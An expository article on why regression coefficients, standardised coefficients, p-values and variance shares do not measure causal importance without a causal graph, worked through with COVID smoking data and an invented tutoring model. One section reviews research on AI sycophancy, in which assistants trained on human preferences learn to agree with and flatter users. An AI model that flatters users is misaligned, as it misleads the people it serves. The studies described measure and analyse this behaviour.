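# Why regression coefficients do not measure importance without a causal graph

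## Regression coefficients and causal graphs

Linear regression predicts one variable, the outcome, from a weighted sum of other variables, the predictors. The weight on each predictor is its coefficient. Many researchers also read the coefficients as a ranking of importance, in which the largest mark the variables that matter most and the signs show whether increasing a variable would raise or lower the outcome. Whether that reading is right depends on how the variables cause one another. The standard tool for working this out is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes.

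A table from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic shows what can go wrong. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, analysed the records of 17,278,392 adults in England, 10,926 of whom had died with COVID-19. They put age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, smoking, obesity and many illnesses into one survival regression. The results are hazard ratios, each of which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another. A hazard ratio is the exponential of a coefficient, so a ratio of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of zero.

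| Predictor | Hazard ratio, all predictors included |
|---|---|
| Age 80 or over, against 50 to 59 | 20.60 |
| Body mass index over 40, against no obesity | 1.92 |
| Male, against female | 1.59 |
| Black ethnicity, against white | 1.48 |
| South Asian ethnicity, against white | 1.45 |
| High blood pressure, against none | 0.89 |
| Current smoking, against never smoking | 0.89 |

Anyone who ranks these rows will conclude that age matters most and that smoking is protective. The 95% confidence interval for smoking runs from 0.82 to 0.97, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result. But when the regression contained only age and sex besides smoking, smokers had a higher estimated risk than non-smokers, with a ratio of 1.07 (interval 0.98 to 1.18). Williamson and colleagues then added the other predictors one at a time and found that chronic respiratory disease accounted for most of the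 change. Adding it alone brought the ratio to 0.98. Smoking causes lung disease, so a regression that includes lung disease compares smokers and non-smokers with the same lung diagnosis, and its smoking coefficient leaves out part of the harm.

Williamson and colleagues warned against reading the 0.89 causally, for this reason. According to the 2023 article *Lost without a cause*, readers did so anyway, and policies followed that may have put vulnerable people at greater risk. Whether or not the article is right about the policies, the misreading is easy to understand, because nothing in the table shows that the number for smoking differs in kind from the one for sex.

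*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of ranking coefficients to the additive form of the model. Every predictor has its own term, so once all predictors are on a common scale, the weights look like contributions. The paper sets two conditions for interpreting the weights. They should be stable from one dataset to the next, and they should make physical sense, so that two nearly identical features do not receive large weights of opposite sign. Strongly correlated predictors can make both conditions fail. These conditions are sensible but not sufficient. The smoking coefficient is very stable because it is estimated from 17 million records, but it does not measure the effect of smoking.

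### What a coefficient is

Take an outcome Y and predictors X₁ to Xₚ, one of which is a constant. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, define the coefficients as the weights b₁ to bₚ that minimise the mean squared error of the prediction,

E[(Y − b₁X₁ − … − bₚXₚ)²],

where E is the average over the whole population. Sampling error plays no part in this definition, so whatever trouble remains is not a matter of too little data. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives the normal equations, E[εXⱼ] = 0 for every predictor, where the residual ε is Y minus its prediction. In words: the best weights leave a residual that is uncorrelated with every predictor. Geometrically, the prediction is the projection of Y onto the predictors, and the coefficients are the weights that describe that projection.

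The residual has this property only because of the minimisation. The property holds whether the predictors cause the outcome, the outcome causes the predictors, or something else causes both. For example, regressing parents' heights on their children's heights leaves a residual with the same property as regressing children's heights on their parents' heights. This is why Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, classes regression coefficients as statistical quantities and not as causal parameters.

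People usually describe a regression coefficient as the change in the outcome per unit of one predictor, "holding the others fixed". The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives this phrase a precise meaning for a predictor of interest, D, and the remaining predictors, W.

1. Predict D from W by least squares and keep the residual, D̃. This is the part of D that W does not predict.
2. Predict Y from W in the same way and keep the residual, Ỹ.
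3. Regress Ỹ on D̃. The slope, E[D̃Ỹ] / E[D̃²], is exactly the coefficient of D in the full regression.

The proof starts with the full regression, Y = β₁D + β₂W + ε, and subtracts from each term the part that W predicts. Y becomes Ỹ, D becomes D̃, and the W term vanishes. The residual ε doesn't change, because W cannot predict any of it. This leaves Ỹ = β₁D̃ + ε, with ε uncorrelated with D̃, which is the regression in step 3.

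The coefficient comes from comparing cases where D is higher than W would suggest with cases where it is lower. These cases already differed in D; nobody changed D or stopped W from responding to it. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with the wages of 5,150 never-married American workers. With education, experience, occupation, industry and region in the regression, the coefficient of being female is the gap in predicted log wage between women and men who match on all of these. If being a woman affects which occupation a person enters, the coefficient leaves out the resulting effect on wages. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the coefficient is a property of the prediction rule and in general has nothing to do with causality.

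The coefficient depends on what is in W because D̃ does. Chernozhukov and colleagues also regressed a measure of sales on log price for 9,212 toy cars listed on Amazon. With price as the only predictor, the 95% interval for its coefficient was −0.008 to 0.050, consistent with more expensive toys selling about as well as cheaper ones or slightly better. Adding indicators for product subcategory changed the interval to −0.026 to 0.036. With 11,546 controls (predictors included to help interpret another predictor's coefficient), including brand and package size, and an estimation method suited to so many, the interval was −0.10 to −0.029. A flexible model that also used the text of the product pages gave an interval of −0.21 to −0.13.

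Each of these is a respectable analysis of the same cars. We have two reasons to trust the last one most as an estimate of what raising a price would do, and both come from outside the data. A famous brand sells more toys and also charges more for them, and according to economic theory, a price rise should reduce sales. Adding more controls is not always better, however. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows that an added control can also move a coefficient away from the effect.

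### Structural equations and interventions

Causal graphs put such outside knowledge into a form that allows calculation. The arrows may not form a cycle, so no variable is a cause of itself. In a linear model every variable also has a structural equation, with one term for each arrow that points into it and a noise term for the causes left out. Suppose that brand strength Z raises both price X and sales Y, and that price acts on sales:

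X = γZ + U₁

Y = αX + βZ + U₂

In *Linear Models*, Pearl (2013) treats a structural equation as an assignment in which the right-hand side determines the left, so it can't be freely rearranged like ordinary algebra. Solving the second equation for X would be numerically correct but would misdescribe how sellers set prices. The numbers α, β and γ are path coefficients, each belonging to one arrow. Missing arrows are also assumptions, and often the strongest ones. Here, for example, we assume that sales do not feed back into price. If two noise terms share a cause that the graph omits, a double-headed arrow joins their variables.

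The equation for Y is often confused with a regression because the two look the same. Its noise term U₂ stands for real causes of sales, which may well correlate with price, whereas the regression residual ε is uncorrelated with price by construction. Shimokawa gives a short proof that the regression coefficients equal the path coefficients when U₂ is uncorrelated with both X and Z. The residuals cannot be used to check this condition, because they are uncorrelated with X and Z whether or not it holds.

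An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant, X = x, and leaves all the other equations alone. If a seller fixes the price, it no longer depends on the brand, and the arrow from Z to X disappears. The total effect of X on Y is the change in the average of Y per unit increase in x under do(X = x). In a linear model, this effect is the same at every level of x, as *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (2022) notes.

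The graph also gives the total effect of X on Y without simulating an intervention. *On Identifying Total Effects in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2012) describes calculating it by multiplying the path coefficients along each directed path from X to Y, meaning each path on which all arrows point forward, and adding the products. A variable between X and Y on such a path is a mediator. A direct effect is the part of the total effect that does not pass through stated mediators. For example, smoking's total effect on death includes deaths through lung disease, but its direct effect excludes them when lung disease is the stated mediator.

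### Which paths carry association

Effects follow only the direction of the arrows, but association can also run against it, so a path here means any route through the graph, whichever way its arrows point. Whether a path carries association depends on how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable, which they can do in only three ways.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable not controlled for | Middle variable controlled for |
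|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | Smoking → lung disease → death | Association passes | Association stops |
| Fork, A ← B → C | Price ← brand → sales | Association passes | Association stops |
| Collider, A → B ← C | Flat battery → car won't start ← empty tank | No association | Association appears |

The fork can also reverse the sign of a coefficient, not just inflate it. Suppose all variables in the brand example are scaled to variance 1, with α = −0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Pearl's formulas then give a slope on price of α + βγ = 0.2 when sales are regressed on price alone, and α = −0.2 when brand is included. Intervening to raise the price by one unit lowers sales by 0.2 units, so here the regression that includes brand gives the correct causal effect.

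Controlling for a collider, which is a common effect of two or more causes, creates an association between causes that had none, unlike controlling for a confounder or a mediator. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated across all cars, but either can stop a car from starting. Among cars that will not start, an empty tank is more likely if the battery is good.

A set of controls blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is among the controls. It also blocks a path that contains a collider if the controls include neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects. An effect of the collider carries information about it, so controlling for the effect partly controls for the collider. If the controls block every path between two variables, the variables are d-separated (the "d" is for "directional"). Regressing one on the other and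 the controls then gives the other a coefficient of exactly zero. Shimokawa derives this for linear models without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise. If a path remains open, the coefficient is generally not zero, unless the contributions of several open paths happen to cancel.

*d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a causality blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, includes an exercise in which a variable can have a nonzero coefficient without affecting the outcome. The variables x, r, s, t, u, v and y form a path in that order. The only collider is t, which also affects a further variable, p. In a regression of y on p, r and x, the coefficient of x is zero because r blocks the path between x and y. Although r has no effect on y and, taken alone, no correlation with it, its coefficient is generally not zero because including p opens the collider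 at t.

Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, apply the rule to tables of regression coefficients, usually the second table in a medical article. Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. Age affects the other three variables, smoking affects HIV infection and stroke, and HIV infection affects stroke. The coefficient of HIV is then its total effect, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every path through a common cause. The coefficient of smoking is only a direct effect, which excludes its effect through HIV. The coefficient of age excludes any effect through smoking or HIV.

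Suppose that an unmeasured factor U affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking coefficient is biased because it includes part of the influence of U. The age coefficient is also biased, because the regression controls for smoking, which is a collider on the path age → smoking ← U → stroke. Dropping smoking from the regression would not solve the problem, because estimating the effect of HIV requires controlling for smoking.

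A single regression applies the same controls to every predictor, even though different predictors may need different controls. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) make this point in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* about associated-factor studies, which they find are still widespread in clinical and epidemiological journals.

### The tutoring example

An invented model with five variables contains all three patterns and is simple enough to check by hand. Its variables are a student's motivation Z, tutoring X, practice M, exam score Y, and an award C that the school bases on both tutoring and score. The noise terms e₁ to e₅ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and every path coefficient is 1.

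| Variable | Structural equation | Directed paths to the score | Total effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Z = e₁ | Z → Y; Z → X → M → Y | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tutoring | X = Z + e₂ | X → M → Y | 1 |
| Practice | M = X + e₃ | M → Y | 1 |
| Exam score | Y = M + Z + e₄ | | |
| Award | C = X + Y + e₅ | none | 0 |

The graph has six arrows. Motivation points to tutoring and to the score, so it is a confounder, a common cause of the two. Tutoring points to practice, and practice points to the score, so practice is a mediator. Tutoring and the score both point to the award, so the award is a collider. Motivation affects the score both directly and through tutoring, forming a triangle. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the makers of DAGitty, a program for drawing causal graphs, uses the same triangle to explain why coefficients in one regression differ in meaning.

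We can confirm the last column by intervening on the variables. If we set tutoring to x for every student, practice becomes x + e₃ and the score becomes x + e₃ + Z + e₄, which averages x, so each unit of tutoring raises the average score by one unit. This effect passes entirely through practice, so the direct effect of tutoring, with practice as the mediator, is 0. With tutoring and practice as the mediators, motivation's direct effect is 1, half of its total effect. The award appears only in its own equation, so giving it to every student would not change any scores.

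The award is still the best single predictor of the score. Substituting the equations into one another gives Y = 2e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ for the score and C = 3e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ for the award. Their covariance is 10 and their variances are 7 and 16, so their correlation is 0.94. The score's correlation is 0.87 with practice, 0.80 with tutoring and 0.76 with motivation. Ranking the variables by correlation therefore puts the award, which has no effect, first and motivation, which has the largest effect, last. Regression coefficients are no more reliable on their own. Tutoring has a total effect of 1, but its coefficient ranges from 1.5 to −0.5 depending on which other variables are in the regression.

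## What "importance" can mean, and which meanings need a graph

An analyst has to decide what "important" means before choosing among these coefficients. The word has at least four common meanings, and the ranking of tutoring and motivation depends on which one is used. In the table below, the fitted model is a regression of the score on these two variables.

| Meaning of "important" | Tutoring | Motivation |
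|---|---|---|
| Predictive relevance: the rise in mean squared error when we drop the variable | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model use: the change in the model's prediction per unit of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect on the score | 1 | 2 |
| Direct effect on the score, with practice as the mediator | 0 | 1 |

Substituting the equation for practice into the one for the score gives Y = X + Z + e₃ + e₄. The noise is uncorrelated with X and Z, so both regression coefficients are 1 and the mean squared error is 2. Without tutoring, the best prediction is 2Z and the error rises to 3. Without motivation, the best prediction is 1.5X and the error rises to 2.5. In general, dropping a predictor D raises the error by β²E[D̃²], where β is its coefficient and D̃ is again the part of D that the other variables do not predict. That part has variance 1 for tutoring and 0.5 for motivation, so including tutoring reduces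 the error more, although the coefficients are equal.

A school that wants to find students likely to fail should care about predictive relevance, and the award is an excellent variable for that purpose. If the school is deciding whether to pay for tutoring, it needs the total effect of tutoring. An auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on applicants' age is asking about model use. A dispute over whether an employer pays women less than men in the same occupation is about a direct effect. Total and direct effects are both kinds of causal relevance, which is what changing a variable would do to the outcome.

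Predictive relevance and model use are also easy to confuse. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a dataset that records height in both centimetres and inches. A model may put all its weight on one column, although both contain the same information about the outcome. A model trained without one of the columns can predict just as well, so neither column has any predictive relevance given the other, even if height predicts the outcome well.

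### The same data with the arrow reversed

Predictive relevance and model use do not require a graph, because the first depends only on the joint distribution of the variables and the second only on the fitted formula. Total and direct effects concern what would happen after an intervention, which the distribution before the intervention does not determine.

Suppose that motivation does not lead students to take tutoring, and that tutoring motivates them instead. Let tutoring X have variance 2, as before, and let

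Z = 0.5X + u

Y = X + Z + e₃ + e₄

where u has variance 0.5 and is independent of the other noise. Motivation still has variance 1 (0.25 × 2 + 0.5), its covariance with tutoring is still 1, and the equation for the score is unchanged. All the variances and covariances are therefore the same as before, and so is every regression coefficient. If the noise is normally distributed, the two models imply exactly the same distribution, and no amount of data could tell them apart.

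But the effects differ. Tutoring now raises the score by 1 through practice and by another 0.5 through motivation, for a total of 1.5. Motivation no longer acts through tutoring, so its total effect falls from 2 to 1, which reverses the ranking. Other graphs also fit the covariances of these three variables.

| Graph | Coefficients of tutoring and motivation | Total effect of tutoring | Total effect of motivation |
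|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation affects tutoring | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutoring affects motivation | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A hidden cause affects both, and neither affects the other | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motivation affects the score, and both affect tutoring | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

The graph in the bottom row would apply to a school that assigns tutoring after seeing the scores. In that case tutoring has no effect on the score, so its direct effect with motivation held fixed is 0. That direct effect is 1 under the other three graphs, so we need a graph to determine direct effects as much as total effects.

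The same argument applies to any formula that takes only these covariances as input. It must return the same answer for all four graphs, even though the correct answers differ. Choosing among the graphs requires more information. For example, if tutoring ended before the exam, the bottom row is impossible, and if the school assigned tutoring by lottery, motivation cannot have affected who received it. When the noise is not normal, methods for discovering graphs from data can sometimes find the direction of an arrow, but they use more than covariances and make their own assumptions. Harel and colleagues likewise conclude that resolving such ambiguities requires further information about the world.

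### Standardising, testing, sharing and shrinking

Analysts who distrust raw coefficients often use other measures of importance. Here are three of them for the same regression, with the t-statistics for a sample of 100 students.

| Measure | Tutoring | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| t-statistic (approximate) | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Share of variance explained (LMG) | 0.39 | 0.32 |

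All three measures rank tutoring first. Their values are the same whether tutoring affects motivation or motivation affects tutoring, but the ranking is correct only in the first case.

A standardised coefficient is the raw coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the predictor and divided by that of the outcome. It does not depend on the units of measurement. Recording tutoring in minutes instead of hours would divide the raw coefficient by 60 but leave the standardised one unchanged. But the standardised coefficient does depend on how much the predictor varies. In a school where e₂, the part of tutoring unrelated to motivation, has variance 0.25 instead of 1, tutoring's standardised coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0.45, although each unit of tutoring helps as much as before.

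A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a coefficient so far from zero. It comes from the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The square of the t-statistic is roughly the sample size times the rise in error from dropping the predictor, divided by the error of the full model. So ranking predictors by p-value is the same as ranking them by predictive relevance. With 10,000 students, both t-statistics would be ten times as large, but the effects would not change.

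Variance shares are meant for correlated predictors. The best-known version is LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. It is also called Shapley regression because each predictor's share equals its Shapley value from game theory. LMG divides R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains, among the predictors. We add the predictors one at a time, record how much each raises R², repeat this for every possible order and average the results for each predictor. If motivation goes first, it raises R² by 0.57 and tutoring adds 0.14. If tutoring goes first, it raises R² by 0.64 and motivation adds 0.07. The averages are 0.39 for tutoring and 0.32 for motivation, which sum to the full regression's R² of 0.71.

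Which order is right depends on the graph. If motivation affects tutoring, motivation should go first, because the variance they explain in common then originates with motivation. Tutoring should go first if it affects motivation. LMG averages the two orders with equal weight, so its shares are not right under either graph.

Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, considers LMG suited to explanation because it is compatible with any causal structure among the predictors. A predictor with a coefficient of zero can still receive a share, which makes sense if it acts through another predictor. Adding practice to our regression reduces tutoring's coefficient to zero, but LMG still gives tutoring 0.24, the same as motivation, and gives practice 0.37. A rival measure, PMVD, gives tutoring nothing. According to Coleman, PMVD in effect assumes that every predictor that matters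 has a direct effect on the outcome. Choosing between the two measures therefore involves a causal judgement. Because LMG is compatible with every causal structure, it cannot tell us which one is true. To learn about causes, Coleman proposes combining several importance measures with correlations and the analyst's judgement.

Lasso and ridge regression address the instability of coefficients when predictors are strongly correlated. Both minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and ridge the sum of their squares. Harel and colleagues write that, with two identical features, both methods make the same predictions, but the lasso gives all the importance to one feature while ridge divides it equally. In fact, the lasso penalty does not determine the split. If the two weights must sum to 1, then 1 and 0, 0.7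 and 0.3, and 0.5 and 0.5 all have the same absolute sum, so the result depends on the software. The squares sum to 1, 0.58 and 0.5, so ridge gives the equal split. Either result reflects the form of the penalty. In the tutoring example, with both predictors on a common scale, increasing the lasso penalty removes motivation first. If motivation affects tutoring, this discards the variable with the larger effect.

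### Transparent models

Defenders of coefficients may reply that the weights of a linear model must be its explanation because, unlike a neural network, the model consists of its weights. This is right for model use. The fitted model in our example computes X + Z, and that formula fully explains how it turns a student's data into a predicted score.

But explaining a prediction is different from explaining the outcome. An even simpler model, which predicts the score from the award alone, has a slope of 10/16, or 0.625. Raising a student's recorded award by one unit raises the prediction by 0.625, but giving the student the award does not change the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) draw the same distinction for more complex models in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They write that methods that divide a prediction among its inputs mostly compute associations relative to some reference,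 and that these associations are causal only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose.

Transparency is still useful because it makes errors easier to find. A teacher who sees a large weight on the award can object that awards come after exams. The objection relies on the teacher's knowledge of the school, which is not in the weights.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

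The same problem arises in research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train assistants partly on human preferences. People compare two responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the assistant may learn to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a regression to look for such a preference.

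They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, more empathetic, more concise and so on, for 23 features in all. They coded each feature as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human choice from all the features together. Its Laplace prior, the Bayesian counterpart of the lasso penalty, pulls the coefficients towards zero.

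The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data and with individual features left out.

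These results justify the word "predictive", because knowing which response agrees more with the user helps to predict the choice even when the other features are known. Sharma and colleagues also wrote that, "all else equal", the data somewhat incentivise agreement. In the regression, this phrase means setting one feature to +1 and all the others to 0. Nobody changed a response to agree more while leaving the rest of it alone. When the user is right, for instance, a correct answer also agrees with the user, so whether the user is right may be a common cause of agreement and preference. Agreement may also make a response seem friendlier or more empathetic, which were both among the other features. The coefficient would then omit part of the effect of agreement, just as the smoking coefficient omits deaths through lung disease. Leaving out measured features one at a time shows how much each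 matters, but an unmeasured cause could matter more.

A later analysis of the same dataset, also observational, suggests that the user's being right plays a part. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of 18,060 pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. But it was 14.7 points for contested moral claims, so validity cannot be the whole explanation.

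Changing the responses themselves is a more direct test, but a language model asked to change one attribute often changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It compares a rewritten response with a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, so that side effects such as corrected typos appear in both. To test the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing average scores made it look as if an initial vowel lowered a reward model's scores, and so did using a single rewrite. The double rewrite gave an effect near zero. For several widely used reward models, comparing average scores also gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did.

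In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied this method to sycophancy and asked people to judge 100 pairs of responses, with three judgements per pair. People chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time, whereas language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. This is evidence against people strongly preferring flattery, but it does not contradict the regression, because the margin of error with 100 pairs is about 10 percentage points, more than the largest shift that Sharma and colleagues estimated. The rewritten responses could also be crude, for example praising the user's "insightful question".

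Experiments on personal advice have found a clearer preference for sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that randomly assigned 1,604 people to an AI that did or did not endorse their side of a conflict. In both, people rated the endorsing responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

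Tone may account for some of this. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, rewrote replies that told people they were in the wrong, making the replies more receptive to those people's views without changing the verdict. On a seven-point scale, the 200 participants rated the new versions 1.50 points higher when a human had written the original and 0.13 points higher when a model had. People can therefore prefer a warmer answer that agrees with them no more than the original did. The rewritten human replies also scored higher on common measures of sycophancy, so those measures confuse tone with agreement. Sharma and colleagues did include politeness, friendliness and empathy in their regression, but if GPT-4's labels for these are imprecise, the coefficient on agreement can still include some of the effect of tone.

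Whether this matters depends on the question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a small amount of optimisation against a reward model changes the rate of agreement in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward across the original model's possible responses to a prompt. If warm responses also tend to express agreement, rewarding warmth alone will make the assistant agree more. A developer who wants to forecast the result of training therefore needs this covariance rather than the regression coefficient, which is estimated with other features held fixed. To learn whether people would still reward an equally warm answer that corrected them, the developer has to vary agreement and warmth separately.

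## Which coefficients are nonzero, and why

When we add the other variables in the tutoring example to the regression one at a time, each one lowers the coefficient of tutoring and improves the prediction of the exam score. The values below are for the whole population.

| Predictors | Tutoring X | Motivation Z | Practice M | Award C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | | | | 0.64 |
| X, Z | 1 | 1 | | | 0.71 |
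| X, Z, M | 0 | 1 | 1 | | 0.86 |
| X, Z, M, C | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

When tutoring is the only predictor, its coefficient includes part of the effect of motivation. Students with one more unit of tutoring have on average half a unit more motivation, which directly raises the score by half a unit. Tutoring's own effect is 1, and the coefficient is therefore 1.5. Including motivation as a predictor removes the extra half and leaves the total effect of tutoring.

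When the regression also includes practice, tutoring's coefficient is 0, because the score's structural equation, Y = M + Z + e₄, contains practice and motivation but not tutoring. Among students with equal practice and motivation, those with more tutoring score no higher on average. The coefficient now equals tutoring's direct effect instead of its total effect.

The award changes every coefficient because it carries information about the score. Since C = X + Y + e₅, subtracting tutoring from the award gives the score plus some noise. Practice plus motivation also gives the score up to noise, and the two noise terms have the same variance. The best prediction is therefore the plain average of the two estimates:

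0.5(M + Z) + 0.5(C − X)

Tutoring has a negative coefficient here only because we subtract it from the award to recover the score. If two students have the same practice, motivation and award, the one who had less tutoring probably has the higher score, because less of that student's award came from tutoring.

### Deriving the coefficients from the inverse covariance matrix

The same reasoning works for any linear graph. Let b_ij be the direct effect of variable j on variable i, let d_i be the variance of i's noise term, and assume the noise terms are independent. Moving all the variables in each structural equation to the left gives Y − M − Z = e₄ for the score and C − X − Y = e₅ for the award. In matrix form, the equations are (I − B)V = e, where V lists the variables, B contains the effects b_ij, I is the identity matrix and e lists the noise terms.

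1. The noise terms have a diagonal covariance matrix, N, with the variances d_i on its diagonal. Solving for V gives the covariance matrix of the variables, S = (I − B)⁻¹N((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ.
2. The inverse of S is Θ = (I − B)ᵀN⁻¹(I − B). Each entry Θ_ij is a sum over the structural equations. For each equation, multiply the number in front of i by the number in front of j, and divide by the variance of that equation's noise.
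3. Now regress the outcome y on all the other variables. Write the residual as a weighted sum of the variables, with weight 1 on y and minus its coefficient on each predictor, and call the list of weights w. The normal equations make the residual uncorrelated with every predictor, so Sw is zero except in the position of y, where it equals the residual variance. Multiplying by Θ shows that w is proportional to y's column of Θ.

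The coefficient of j is therefore −Θ_yj/Θ_yy, and the residual variance is 1/Θ_yy. Filling in the entries gives

coefficient of j = [b_yj/d_y + b_jy/d_j − Σₖ b_ky b_kj/d_k] / [1/d_y + Σₖ b_ky²/d_k]

where k runs over the outcome's direct effects, leaving out j itself in the numerator. The numerator has three parts.

| Part | Expression | Nonzero when |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | b_yj/d_y | j directly affects the outcome |
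| Consequence | b_jy/d_j | the outcome directly affects j |
| Collider | −Σₖ b_ky b_kj/d_k | j and the outcome both directly affect some third variable k (individual terms can cancel) |

Each part of j's coefficient comes from an equation that contains both j and the outcome. This can be the equation for the outcome, for j, or for an effect they share. If no equation contains both, the coefficient is zero. Loh and Bühlmann (2013) prove this in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, without assuming normally distributed noise.

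In the tutoring example, the score appears in its own equation and in the award's, so the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. Tutoring shares only the award's equation with the score, so its numerator is the collider part, −1, and its coefficient is −0.5. Practice and motivation each have a cause part of 1, and the award has a consequence part of 1, so all three have coefficients of 0.5.

The denominator measures how precisely the other variables determine the outcome. Its first term comes from the outcome's causes, and each effect of the outcome adds another term. Including an effect therefore shrinks the coefficients of direct causes even if no collider part is involved. If the school based the award on the score alone, tutoring's coefficient would be 0, but the coefficients of practice and motivation would still be 0.5 instead of 1. Shimokawa explains that this is why the usual graphical rule for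 estimating a direct effect excludes effects of the outcome from the controls.

When none of the regressors is an effect of the outcome, the formula reduces to b_yj. Every coefficient is then a direct effect, provided the noise terms are independent.

The formula also covers smaller regressions if we first rewrite the equations. The award affects none of the other variables, so we can leave it out by deleting its equation, which gives the third row of the table. To leave out practice too, we substitute its equation into the score's. Tutoring is then a direct cause of the score among the remaining variables, and its coefficient is 1. If we left out motivation, however, it would become part of the noise in both tutoring and the score, so N would no longer be diagonal.

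### The Markov blanket

In the full regression, only the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects can have nonzero coefficients. These variables form the outcome's Markov blanket. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, call them the outcome's parents, children and spouses, and define the blanket as the smallest set that contains all the information the variables carry about the outcome. Some authors call this smallest set the Markov boundary and use "blanket" for any set that contains all that information.

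The graph determines the blanket in this way if the distribution is faithful, meaning that the only independencies in the data are those that d-separation implies. The blanket is the smallest set of predictors that does as well as possible if the learning method is flexible enough and the measure of success rewards getting the outcome's whole probability distribution right (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010, *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*).

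All four predictors in the tutoring example are in the score's Markov blanket. If we added a fifth variable, family background, that affected only motivation, it would be outside the blanket and its coefficient in the full regression would be zero. But if each unit of family background raised motivation by one unit, its total effect on the score would be 2, equal to motivation's and larger than any other variable's. A nonzero coefficient shows that a variable is close to the outcome in the graph, but not whether it is a cause, an effect or a spouse.

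### A simulation with eight predictors

In *Trying to outrun causality with machine learning*, Vowels (2024) simulated 10,000 cases from a known linear graph to test how causal structure affects measures of importance. The letters in this graph are unrelated to those in the tutoring example.

- The variable of interest, X, affects the outcome Y only through D. One unit of X lowers D by 2, and one unit of D lowers Y by 1, so the total effect of X is 2.
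- K also affects Y directly, with an effect of 2.
- A affects both X and K, and C affects X.
- F is an effect of X, G is an effect of D, and H is an effect of Y.

All eight predictors are strongly correlated with the outcome. The correlation is 0.92 for X, and the weakest, for K, is −0.59. Vowels fitted a regression with all the predictors and then removed some of them. The formula, applied to the simulation's equations in their original units, gives these coefficients:

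| Predictors removed | X | K | D | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | |
| H and D | 1 | 2 | | −0.5 | |
| H, D and G | 2 | 2 | | | |

A, C and F have coefficients of zero throughout, and the fitted regressions followed this pattern. With all eight predictors, K and H had large coefficients, D had the next largest, and the other five were close to zero. Without H, only K and D had large coefficients. X's coefficient became large once D was removed, but Vowels expected an unbiased estimate of X's effect only after removing G as well, because G still carries information about D.

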